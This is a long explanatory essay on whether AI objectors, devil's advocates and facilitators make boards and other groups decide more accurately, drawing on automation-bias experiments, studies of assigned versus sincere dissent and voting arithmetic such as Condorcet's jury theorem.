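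Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both kinds of error partly by attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. Skitka's students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick throughout each flight, which left them less attention for the gauges. If an AI has summarised the accounts, a director with a long agenda may likewise spend her time on other papers.

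Training and experience do not seem to prevent this. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators that would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

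A pilot who sees a fire warning has to act quickly, whereas a board can usually postpone a vote. An LLM also gives reasons for its objection, which a cockpit warning does not. Directors can check those reasons, which should help them catch a bad objection. But the reasons also make a bad objection more persuasive, especially to a director who has only skimmed the papers and has no counterargument of her own.

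### A second pair of eyes

Because a board has several members, one of them might catch what the others miss. Skitka tested this by having 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly as crews. Each pair had a pilot and a co-pilot, who were both responsible for watching the instruments.

There was no significant difference between the pairs and people working alone. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong prompts. Mosier's group ran a companion study with professional pilots at NASA. It had no solo pilots, so it could not show whether a second pilot helped, but Skitka reports that automation bias was still a problem for those crews.

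Skitka also found that telling students they must verify every prompt made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them in advance followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But the explanation did not help them notice events that the aid missed. A board that trained its directors in the same way might get better at rejecting the AI's bad objections but not at finding problems the AI overlooks.

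A second person may not help, partly because of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Aviation Today's article adds that people may also loaf when their teammate is a computer. If so, a student working alone with the aid was already relying on a partner, and a co-pilot just added another.

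But these crews were quite unlike a board. The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they watched the instruments, and nobody had to discuss a decision or defend it to colleagues. Directors talk to each other, which might expose bad advice that they would follow if they were only watching a screen.

### When a group talks it over

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested whether discussion helps people make decisions with AI advice. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, the same task as in the later devil's advocate experiment by Chiang and colleagues. They saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that several American states have used. Some decided alone, while others discussed each case by text in groups of two or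 three until they all agreed. Before starting, all participants practised on a set of cases and saw how often they and COMPAS had been right.

| | 93 individuals | 92 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups accepted more of the AI's predictions, both correct and wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Discussion made people defer more to the AI but did not make them noticeably better at judging its advice.

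To explain the difference between groups and individuals, Chiang and colleagues examined the chat logs. Many groups began by discussing the AI's prediction, which suggests anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But the individuals had also seen the prediction first, so anchoring can explain the difference only if discussion strengthens it. Hearing other opinions could just as easily weaken it.

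People may also have gone along with the rest of their group. Once one member suggests going with the AI, the others can agree without settling their argument. In one group, a member thought that a man who had stolen a car would probably reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member gave in, despite having pointed out in another message that the machine was wrong on many of the practice cases.

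Something similar may be happening on company boards. McEnteggart told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. A split vote often means that directors have noticed different things about a deal. If they let the AI decide, they can end the meeting without finding out what those things were.

The groups sometimes overruled the AI. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept its advice when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, but reject it when somebody is confident that it is wrong. In one chat, a member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others abandoned the AI's prediction. Groups that correctly overruled the AI were more confident (4.09 out of 5) than individuals who did so (3.81).

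A board would probably defer less than the participants did, because they were anonymous strangers with little knowledge of criminal justice. In a pilot study, people who judged the same cases without the AI were right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, so the participants had good reason to want help. Directors usually know more about their own company than the participants knew about criminal justice.

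The AI also gave its prediction before anyone had spoken, so it was not dissenting from an established group view. People who have argued for a deal for an hour may be much less willing to give it up. An AI that speaks first could prevent some of that argument, though nobody would think of it as a dissenter.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, had a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six teams of four. Everyone received advice from what looked like a chatbot, but the researchers had written its answers in advance. Thirteen of the answers were correct, including the first nine, which were meant to build trust before the mistakes began.

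The teams were less likely than the individuals to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. Teams that saw the AI's advice before their discussion finished with 79% of the puzzles right, and teams that saw it afterward finished with 75%. Individuals got 69%, almost the same as the AI's 68%. The study had too few teams to rule out chance as the reason they outscored the AI.

The difference between the two experiments may come from the tasks. A student who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why her answer is right and the AI's is wrong, but nobody can prove in a chat that a particular defendant will reoffend. Most board decisions are more like predicting reoffending, because a director who thinks a merger will fail cannot prove it in advance. But some of an AI's objections rest on claims that people can check, such as the size of a debt or the wording of a contract,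 and a board might do as well as Natali's teams on those.

### How approval becomes a rubber stamp

If directors do defer, requiring them to make the final decision may not provide much protection. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. The policies depend on people being able to oversee an algorithm effectively, and Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

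People defer to algorithms partly because they lack time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's remark that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. To overrule an algorithm properly, a reviewer has to examine the case almost as closely as if there were no algorithm, and an organisation that bought it to save time is unlikely to allow for that. So the reviewer glances at the recommendation and approves it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

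Lawmakers still rely on keeping a human "in the loop" as a safeguard. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this is quickly becoming the default in American policy on government AI, and that it appears in both the White House's national framework and new state legislation.

Green writes about officials who process large numbers of cases. A board makes a few big decisions and can spend hours on each, so directors should find it easier to examine the AI's reasoning. But they may have less opportunity to learn when to trust it. An official who handles a hundred cases a month might begin to notice which kinds the algorithm gets wrong, while a director who considers two acquisitions a year probably will not.

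Mark Freebairn, who runs the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool that few of them fully understand. He said people assume that AI is impartial, and he asked how anyone could test whether an algorithm's answer is right. His firm recruits human directors, so he has an interest in their seeming hard to replace, but the experiments give his worry some support.

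The result would differ a little from groupthink as Janis described it, in which members suppress their doubts to preserve unity. Directors who defer to an AI may never develop any doubts. Suppose that five directors each ask the same AI about a deal before a meeting, and it advises all of them against it. They arrive in agreement, and each takes the other four's views as confirmation, although all five are repeating the AI's opinion. A chair who looks for signs of pressure to conform will find none.

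### When deferring is the better policy

Supporters of AI can reply that deferring is sensible if the AI is more accurate than the group. Students who had Skitka's monitoring aid did better overall than students without it, despite the mistakes it caused, so ignoring it would have made them less accurate. On the 88 events where the aid gave correct prompts, students who had it averaged 83 correct responses, compared with 72 for the others.

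The effect of deferring to an AI depends heavily on its accuracy. In a 2023 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups followed correct AI advice 76% of the time and rejected wrong advice 32% of the time. At those rates, groups advised by an AI that was right in 90% of cases would make the correct prediction about 72% of the time (0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 32%). Individuals, who deferred less, would be correct about 61% of the time. With an AI that was right in 40% of cases, groups would be correct about 50% of the time and individuals about 53%.

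Even the deferential groups would do much worse than the 90% they could reach by always following the better AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people generally tend to lower the performance of an AI that is better than they are. To improve on it, they would have to know when it was wrong, and they usually can't tell.

But people may pay less attention as the AI gets better. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* discusses an experiment in which recruiters who used a worse AI did better than recruiters who used a good one, on a measure that took account of their confidence. One interpretation is that the good AI let them stop thinking. The result was barely statistically significant, though, and Collins doubts that it would replicate. He also thinks it very likely that the good AI by itself beat the recruiters on that measure. If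 he is right, the recruiters did more harm by departing from the good AI's judgments than by paying too little attention.

A board that wants to use this argument has to know that its AI is more accurate than its directors on the decision in front of them. Chiang and colleagues could count how many defendants reoffended, but a board may wait years to find out whether an acquisition has worked. An AI's good results on other tasks are some evidence, but they do not show that it can judge whether two particular companies will work well together.

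The argument also applies only to an AI that is trying to give the right answer, not to one programmed to object, however capable the underlying model is. If seven out of ten proposed acquisitions deserve approval, a board that always defers to a programmed objector will wrongly reject those seven.

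## The arithmetic of when a dissenter makes a group more accurate

An AI dissenter's effect on a board's accuracy depends on four quantities, whether the board learns from the dissenter, ignores it or defers to it. Suppose each decision is a yes-or-no question with a right answer, and the AI gives its view after the board reaches a provisional decision. If they agree, the board keeps its decision. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

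Let R be the chance that the AI is right and the board wrong, and W the chance that the AI is wrong and the board right. When they disagree, the board switches to the AI's answer with probability a if the AI is right and probability b if the AI is wrong. Each good switch removes an error and each bad switch adds one, so:

gain in accuracy = aR − bW

Researchers who study reliance on AI measure much the same quantities. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses one score that corresponds to a and another that corresponds to 1 − b, the share of correct decisions that people keep when the AI wrongly disagrees.

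Suppose the board and the AI are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the board is. The board is wrong in 30% of decisions and the AI is right in 70% of those, so R is 0.21. By the same reasoning, W is also 0.21. If the board accepts 60% of the AI's good objections and 20% of its bad ones, it gains 0.6 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.21, or 8.4 percentage points. Its accuracy rises to 78.4%, even though the AI is no more accurate than the board was alone. The table compares this with four other cases, all with made-up values of a and b.

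| | R | W | a | b | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% right, independent errors | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +8.4 |
| Both 70% right, both wrong together 24% of the time | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +2.4 |
| Board 70% right, always follows an AI that is 90% right | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | +20 |
| Board 70% right, programmed objector | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +4 |
| Board 90% right, programmed objector | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −12 |

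### Ignoring and deferring

If a board ignores its AI, a and b are both close to 0 and so is the gain, however good the AI is. If it always defers, a and b are both 1 and the gain is R − W, which equals the AI's accuracy minus the board's. A board that is right 70% of the time gains 20 percentage points by deferring to an AI that is right 90% of the time, gains nothing by deferring to one as accurate as itself, and loses 10 points by deferring to one that is right 60% of the time.

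If the AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the board's, accepting 60% of its good objections and 20% of its bad ones would raise the board's accuracy from 70% to 84.8%, which is still below the AI's alone. To beat the AI, the board would have to accept about 80% of the good objections and no more than 20% of the bad ones. This seems hard in practice. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

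Knowing how often a group follows its AI isn't enough to tell whether the AI helps. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making (2022)* gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. These people are always right if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but are right just a third of the time if they override it only when it is right.

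One way to make a larger than b is to take the AI's confidence into account. In *Human-AI Complementarity (2025)*, an AI rated answers with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for a majority of human raters. But in the cases where the AI was least confident, the humans were more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Using the human answer for those cases and the AI's for the rest was more accurate than using either alone.

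*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which expert quiz teams came close to the ideal. They adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time and kept 98% of their own correct answers. However, about half the time they had started with no answer or one they weren't confident in, so they had little to give up.

### Mistakes in common

In the second row of the table, the board and the AI are as accurate as before but tend to be wrong about the same decisions. Out of 100 decisions, the board gets 30 wrong and the AI gets 24 of those wrong too, which leaves only 6 that the AI could correct. The gain falls from 8.4 points to 2.4, even though the board responds to objections just as well as before.

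Guo and colleagues give a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. If each is wrong 30% of the time, the probability that both are wrong is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Independent judges are therefore both wrong 9% of the time, and a rate of 24% implies a correlation of about 0.71.

They also argue that above a certain correlation, no rule based only on the two answers and each side's confidence can beat the better judge. For two equally accurate judges, they put this limit at a correlation roughly equal to the judges' accuracy. The approximation works best when accuracy is near 50%. The correlation in the example is about at that limit. If the approximation holds, the board could not gain even 2.4 points by siding with whoever was more confident. To improve, it would have to learn something from the discussion, which the theory leaves out.

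Real errors seem to lie between these two examples. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's model Sonnet with committees of three people, who answered separately, on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were about AI behaviour, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Sonnet was right and the committee wrong on 15.5% of questions (R), and the reverse was true on 12.7%. If their errors had been independent, R would have been about 24%.

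If the committees had accepted 60% of Sonnet's good objections and 20% of its bad ones, they would have gained 6.8 points, compared with 15.5 for perfect judgement. But when Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing between the human answer and an AI's, even the best averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two on its own.

Shared evidence causes another problem if people count it twice. Suppose a director knows three facts in favour of a deal and two against it, all equally important. The AI has read the same papers, and it objects because of the same two facts. If she treats its objection as new evidence, she counts four facts against the deal and three in favour, and changes her mind even though she has learned no new facts.

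Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show mathematically that people who overlook the overlap between their own evidence and their AI's can become less accurate as the AI gets more capable. For someone who also gives the AI's view full weight, the danger arises when she already has more than half of the AI's evidence. Giving the AI's view less weight can then protect her.

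### An AI that always objects

A programmed objector always disagrees with the board, so it is right exactly when the board is wrong. If the board's accuracy is g, the objector is right in a share R = 1 − g of cases and wrong in a share W = g.

Suppose a dissenter leads a board to correct 60% of its wrong decisions (a = 0.6) and overturn 20% of its right ones (b = 0.2). If the board is right 70% of the time without the dissenter, then over 100 decisions it corrects 18 errors and makes 14 new ones, so its accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. If it is right 90% of the time, it corrects 6 of its 10 errors but makes 18 new ones, so its accuracy falls by 12 points.

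A board gains accuracy only if a/b is greater than g/(1 − g). At 70% accuracy, it has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to accept a good objection as a bad one, and at 90%, more than nine times as likely. A programmed objector therefore helps only groups that can tell good objections from bad ones, and groups that are already more accurate have to be better at telling them apart.

### What a seventh vote adds

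An AI with a vote can affect the outcome without persuading anyone. Calculations of how much this helps usually start from a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem applies to majority votes between two options when voters judge independently and all have the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Under these conditions, odd-sized groups become more accurate as they grow, with accuracy approaching 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 83.7% with five and 87.4% with seven.

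Suppose a board has six human members, each independently right 70% of the time, and an AI casts a seventh vote. The AI's vote decides the outcome only if the humans split three to three. There are 20 ways for three of the six to be right, so the chance of a tie is 20 × 0.7³ × 0.3³, or 18.5%. If the board would otherwise settle ties by tossing a coin, adding an AI that is right 90% of the time raises the board's accuracy from 83.7% to 91.1%.

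The AI's vote helps much less if the members copy each other. Suppose that in 80% of decisions everyone follows one member, and in the other 20% they judge independently. Ties then occur in only 3.7% of decisions. The board's own accuracy falls to 72.7%, which leaves more room for improvement, but the AI's vote adds only about 1.5 percentage points.

A persuasive AI could help this board much more. If the AI's errors are independent of the board's, and the board accepts 60% of its good objections and 20% of its bad ones, accuracy rises by about 13 points.

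The result also holds when voters don't all copy at once. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a standard model in which each voter separately either copies an outside opinion leader or judges alone. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the chance of copying. When each of six voters has an 80% chance of copying, the correlation is 0.64 and ties are even rarer, at about 1.3%.

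A board could make the AI's vote matter more by collecting votes before anyone can copy another member's vote. In *The hybrid confirmation tree (2026)*, a human and an AI decide separately, and a second human decides only if they disagree. This method was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among humans and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

Alternatively, the board could give a more accurate AI more than one vote. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes (2013)*, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability p is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

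weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Shapley and Grofman (1984) also studied the best rule for independent voters when neither answer is more likely at the start, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. Under this rule, a voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right 90% of the time gets about 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time. An AI with that weight would overrule a four-to-two majority of the six-member board but not a five-to-one majority. If everyone judged independently, the board's accuracy would be 93.2%, up from 91.1% when the AI has one ordinary vote.

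A unanimous board can use the same reasoning to decide how seriously to take a lone objection. Each independent vote from someone who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by 7/3. The chance that the majority is right therefore depends on its margin, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. With 14 advisers of that accuracy, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is eight to six.

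If six directors have independently backed a deal and an equally accurate AI objects, the directors are still 98.6% likely to be right and should reject the objection. But if five of them just followed the sixth, their six votes count as one, so the chance that they are right is 50% and they should reopen the question. The directors may not know which case applies, because those who followed a colleague may think they made up their own minds.

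Adding more AI voters only partly helps, because they share errors too. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) calculate that if each voter is right 70% of the time and the underlying correlation between voters' judgements is 0.6, the majority of even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 25% of the time. They measured roughly that correlation between different families of AI models.

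### What the formula leaves out

All of this assumes there is a right answer. Directors deciding whether to close a profitable factory that pollutes a river may agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much the river matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers. The theorems can still apply if the standard for a right answer doesn't depend on how the group decides. If a board's only task is to maximise long-term profit, for example, closing the factory is either right or wrong by that standard, even if the directors never find out which. But unless they find out, they can't measure R, W, a or b for their own decisions.

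The formula also weights all mistakes equally. When a programmed objector opposes 100 acquisitions that a 90% accurate board wants to make, the board avoids 6 bad purchases and misses 18 good ones. If a bad purchase costs more than three times as much as a missed good one, the board gains overall despite being right less often. For the same reason, Li and Hai find that a committee should require more votes for approval when wrongly accepting a proposal does more harm.

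Finally, the formula only allows a group to keep its own answer or take the AI's, so it leaves out any gain from finding a third answer. The quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the humans nor the AI had started with it.

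## Whether programmed dissent works as well as sincere dissent

An AI that objects to every deal helps a board only if the directors can tell its good objections from its bad ones. They may not try very hard, because they know it was told to object. If a colleague made the same argument, the directors would know she had looked at the deal and concluded it was bad. Psychologists have compared assigned and sincere dissent in people, and their results are relevant to AI because experiments with AI objectors have mostly tested assigned dissent.

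### The same words, with and without a role

Nemeth ran her first comparison in 1998 and describes it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for "pain and suffering" in a personal injury case, and every participant favoured a low award, below $150,000. Each then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them in advance.

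For some participants, the other three all agreed with them. For the rest, one of the three argued for a high award, either because this was apparently his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the view they already held, so the role, which is meant to make people doubt their plan, seems to have helped them defend it.

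This weakens the argument that even a mistaken objection makes people think harder, because the evidence for it came from dissenters who seemed sincere. Directors who see an objection as an exercise may spend the time composing rebuttals and become more confident in a bad deal.

The devil's advocate might have failed because nobody knew what he really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by having groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in every group, but she played a sincere dissenter in some groups and a devil's advocate in the others. Participants in the devil's advocate groups knew that she disagreed with her assigned position, knew that she agreed with it, or did not know her opinion. All participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

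People who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of the devil's advocates. What participants knew about the advocate's own opinion made no difference. The experimenter's request that she play the role removed the advantage even when they knew she believed what she was arguing.

Nemeth suggests that a role-player does not show the courage of a real dissenter, and that people talk to a role-player differently because "you can't persuade someone who is playing a part to change his position". She proposed these explanations after seeing the results, so the experiments did not test them.

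The words were the same every time, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about the dissenter. A more capable LLM can write better objections, but they may not help if directors discount an objection because somebody ordered it.

The findings of these experiments may not apply to boards. Nemeth measured participants' thoughts and solutions, not their decisions, and a personal injury case has no correct award, so more balanced thinking may not have led to a better award. The scripted dissenters also couldn't answer participants' questions, but an LLM can.

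### When nobody in the group disagrees

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues compared real and assigned disagreement among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, whom they put into groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate procedure.

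The researchers measured how much more each group sought information that supported its favourite option than information that might count against it. Real differences of opinion prevented this bias better than the devil's advocate procedure did. Part of the effect seems to have come from lower confidence, presumably because people who find that a colleague disagrees become less sure they are right and look for evidence on both sides.

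An AI objector doesn't change the directors' own opinions. If they all like a deal before the meeting, their agreement with each other can still reassure them after the AI has spoken.

Charles Schwenk's review of earlier research is more favourable to devil's advocates. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, Schwenk found that individuals with a devil's advocate made better judgements than individuals without one. In a later experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that worked from an expert's advice. They also did better than groups that used "dialectical inquiry", in which the critic has to propose a rival plan as well as attack the existing one.

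Schwenk's finding is compatible with Nemeth's. He asked whether a devil's advocate is better than none, while she asked mainly whether a devil's advocate is as good as a sincere dissenter. Every group in her 2001 experiment, as she describes it, included dissent, so the experiment can't show that the devil's advocates were useless. The two also measured different outcomes, and a person who hears a plan's weaknesses could judge it better without thinking of any new solutions.

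If a director privately opposes a deal, her sincere objection would probably help the board more than one assigned to an AI, so the chair should try to draw it out. If all the directors sincerely support the deal, the only dissent available is assigned, and Schwenk's review gives some reason to think that is better than none.

A group can also bring in a sincere dissenter from outside. The Catholic Church had used a devil's advocate in deciding on saints since 1587, but dropped the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church judged his argument irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that Hitchens still made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, though nobody can know what it would have decided without him.

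### AI objectors in live groups

The experiment by Chiang and colleagues with GPT-3.5-turbo is the most direct test of whether an AI objector improves decisions, because its questions had right answers. It involved 350 people in 120 groups, mostly of three. For each of eight defendants, members first predicted on their own whether the defendant would reoffend, and then saw a separate AI's prediction. They discussed the case and predicted again, and the majority's prediction became the group's decision.

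Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, and the researchers told them about it in advance, so they knew its objections weren't sincere. It opposed either the AI's prediction or the majority's initial prediction, and was either static or interactive. The static version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing afterward. The interactive version checked each message for an argument for the prediction it was supposed to oppose, and replied if it found one.

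Only the interactive version that challenged the AI's prediction produced a significant gain in accuracy, of 0.135 standard deviations. If groups get about 60% of cases right, that is about 6.6 percentage points, or one extra correct prediction in every 15.

The evidence for this gain is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.269, so the true effect could be close to zero, and the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Chiang and colleagues compared four versions with the control groups. Even if none of them worked, the chance that at least one would pass that threshold could be as high as about 19%.

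The versions that attacked the majority had no significant effect, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the target matters. The direct comparison between attacking the AI and attacking the majority gave a p-value of 0.064. Only 17 groups had the interactive version that attacked the majority, so a modest benefit could easily have been missed.

The successful version also opposed the majority only when the majority had agreed with the AI's prediction. It argued against that prediction, and each case had only two possible answers, so whenever the AI and the majority differed, it was arguing for the majority's answer. The result therefore better supports using one AI to check another's advice than using one to challenge a board's plan.

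Some of the AI objector's behavior in the chat logs might help a group, and some might make people stop listening. The interactive versions sometimes asked quiet members for their opinions, and one reminded a group that the defendant was 21, not a juvenile. But they also repeated themselves or asked for facts that nobody had. One participant responded to the repetition with "Let the devil dance by its own".

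People who worked with the successful version rated their teammates' information 3.82 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.41 in groups with no devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues think that constant argument made people uncomfortable even as it improved their predictions. A board that chose its AI based on its directors' preferences might therefore reject the only version that had helped.

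The opposite can happen too, with people liking an objector that changes nothing. In the 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, 96 people in 24 groups made one decision without AI and one with either a GPT-4o objector or the relay that also passed on the junior's private messages. The juniors' average ratings, out of 7, were:

| | No AI | Objector | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
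| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors felt less marginalised and were more satisfied when the AI objected. One participant said they felt they were not "the only one who stood out" because the AI disagreed too. An AI dissenter may therefore give a doubter some of the support that Asch's students got from a human ally, even if everyone knows it is a machine.

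The seniors still usually got their way, and Lee and Lee conclude that neither kind of AI was enough to change the outcomes. The task had no right answer, so a change might not have been an improvement. The juniors' higher satisfaction shows that the discussion felt better to them, but not that the seniors took the objections into account.

The relay nearly reverses Nemeth's experiment. Nemeth assigned a role to someone who believed their own words, while the relay presented a junior's sincere opinion as a machine's. In both cases, the audience did not see a sincere dissenter. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and several participants thought people might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person.

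The seniors also noticed that the AI changed its position when the group did. This is to be expected of a programmed objector, which has to oppose the new favourite when the group switches candidates. But these shifts made the AI seem contrarian and less credible. Lee and Lee warn that powerful members may rebut an AI's objections to strengthen their own position, much as Nemeth's participants did with a devil's advocate.

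The study doesn't seem to be independent of the 2025 one by Lee and colleagues, which also reported that an objector raised satisfaction. In both, juniors with the objector gave an average safety rating of 4.08, with the same spread, and their ratings of the decision also match. The 12 groups in the earlier paper are probably among the 24 in the later one, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence for the objector.

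If so, the contrast between the two kinds of AI is larger than the table shows. The juniors who had the objector rated their safety at only 3.67 without it. All 24 juniors averaged 4.25 without AI, so the 12 who had the relay must have averaged about 4.83 without it. With the relay, their average fell to 3.17.

### AI facilitators that take no side

An AI might help a group share what it knows without arguing against anything. In Alsobay's experiment, 1,475 people in groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Someone who knew all ten facts about each city would score Eldoron 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the task was a hidden profile, in which each member began with only some of the facts, and those facts put Myloria ahead.

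GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, encouraging people to share what they knew and keeping track of pros and cons. Assisted groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than unassisted groups. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of assisted groups and 39% of unassisted groups. But only 23% of assisted groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of unassisted groups, a difference that was not statistically significant.

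Most groups had enough information to choose Eldoron and still chose another city, so a shortage of shared facts can't be the whole explanation. If each group had simply added up the pros and cons it mentioned, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of those without help would have chosen Eldoron. The groups gave much more weight to points about Myloria, which everyone had liked at the start, than to points about Eldoron.

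A facilitator can get people to mention Eldoron's advantages, but a dissenter may also be needed to argue that they outweigh Myloria's. The GPT-5 facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested could do this, since it sometimes played devil's advocate. Groups that had it chose the right candidate more often, whether it wrote to the whole group or messaged members privately. They also exchanged more messages signalling agreement, so its occasional objections did not stop them from reaching a decision.

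The objections may not explain the difference between the two experiments, even though success rates without AI were similar in both. Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model, smaller groups and messages timed to suit the discussion. Isolating the effect of the objections would require testing the same facilitator with and without them.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* that an AI can influence a decision without taking a side. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. After five minutes, each member submitted a preferred split. Groups whose members agreed more had a larger say in where the money went.

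The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second used Gemini either to summarise the discussion or to step in when the discussion was going wrong, and compared both with having no AI. Gemini stepped in most often because people had agreed too early or without giving reasons, so it questioned their agreement without opposing any particular choice.

Neither version of the AI significantly increased agreement, though there was little room for it to rise because scores after discussion were already around 91 out of 100 in the first round. But compared with no AI, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less when the AI stepped in to fix problems and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Parisi and colleagues found in the transcripts that the AI often repeated unusual proposals, which could make one member's suggestion seem like a natural starting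 point for everyone.

The researchers had not planned this analysis, so someone should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures. Still, it raises a concern about summaries, because directors can allow for the bias of an AI they know is arguing against a deal, but they have less reason to be suspicious of a summary. Participants in the second study often praised the AI for including everyone, although it made no clear difference to how evenly people took part.

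### Objections that people work out for themselves

Nemeth recommends one substitute for a sincere dissenter. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes a company whose staff decide to buy a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then have to answer questions about it. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent", because people who seriously imagine being wrong start to see the disadvantages for themselves.

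An LLM could write such a memo in a minute, but if the benefit comes from the days of thought that go into writing one, directors who read a finished memo will miss most of it. They might gain more by writing the case against the deal themselves and asking the AI to find weaknesses in it.

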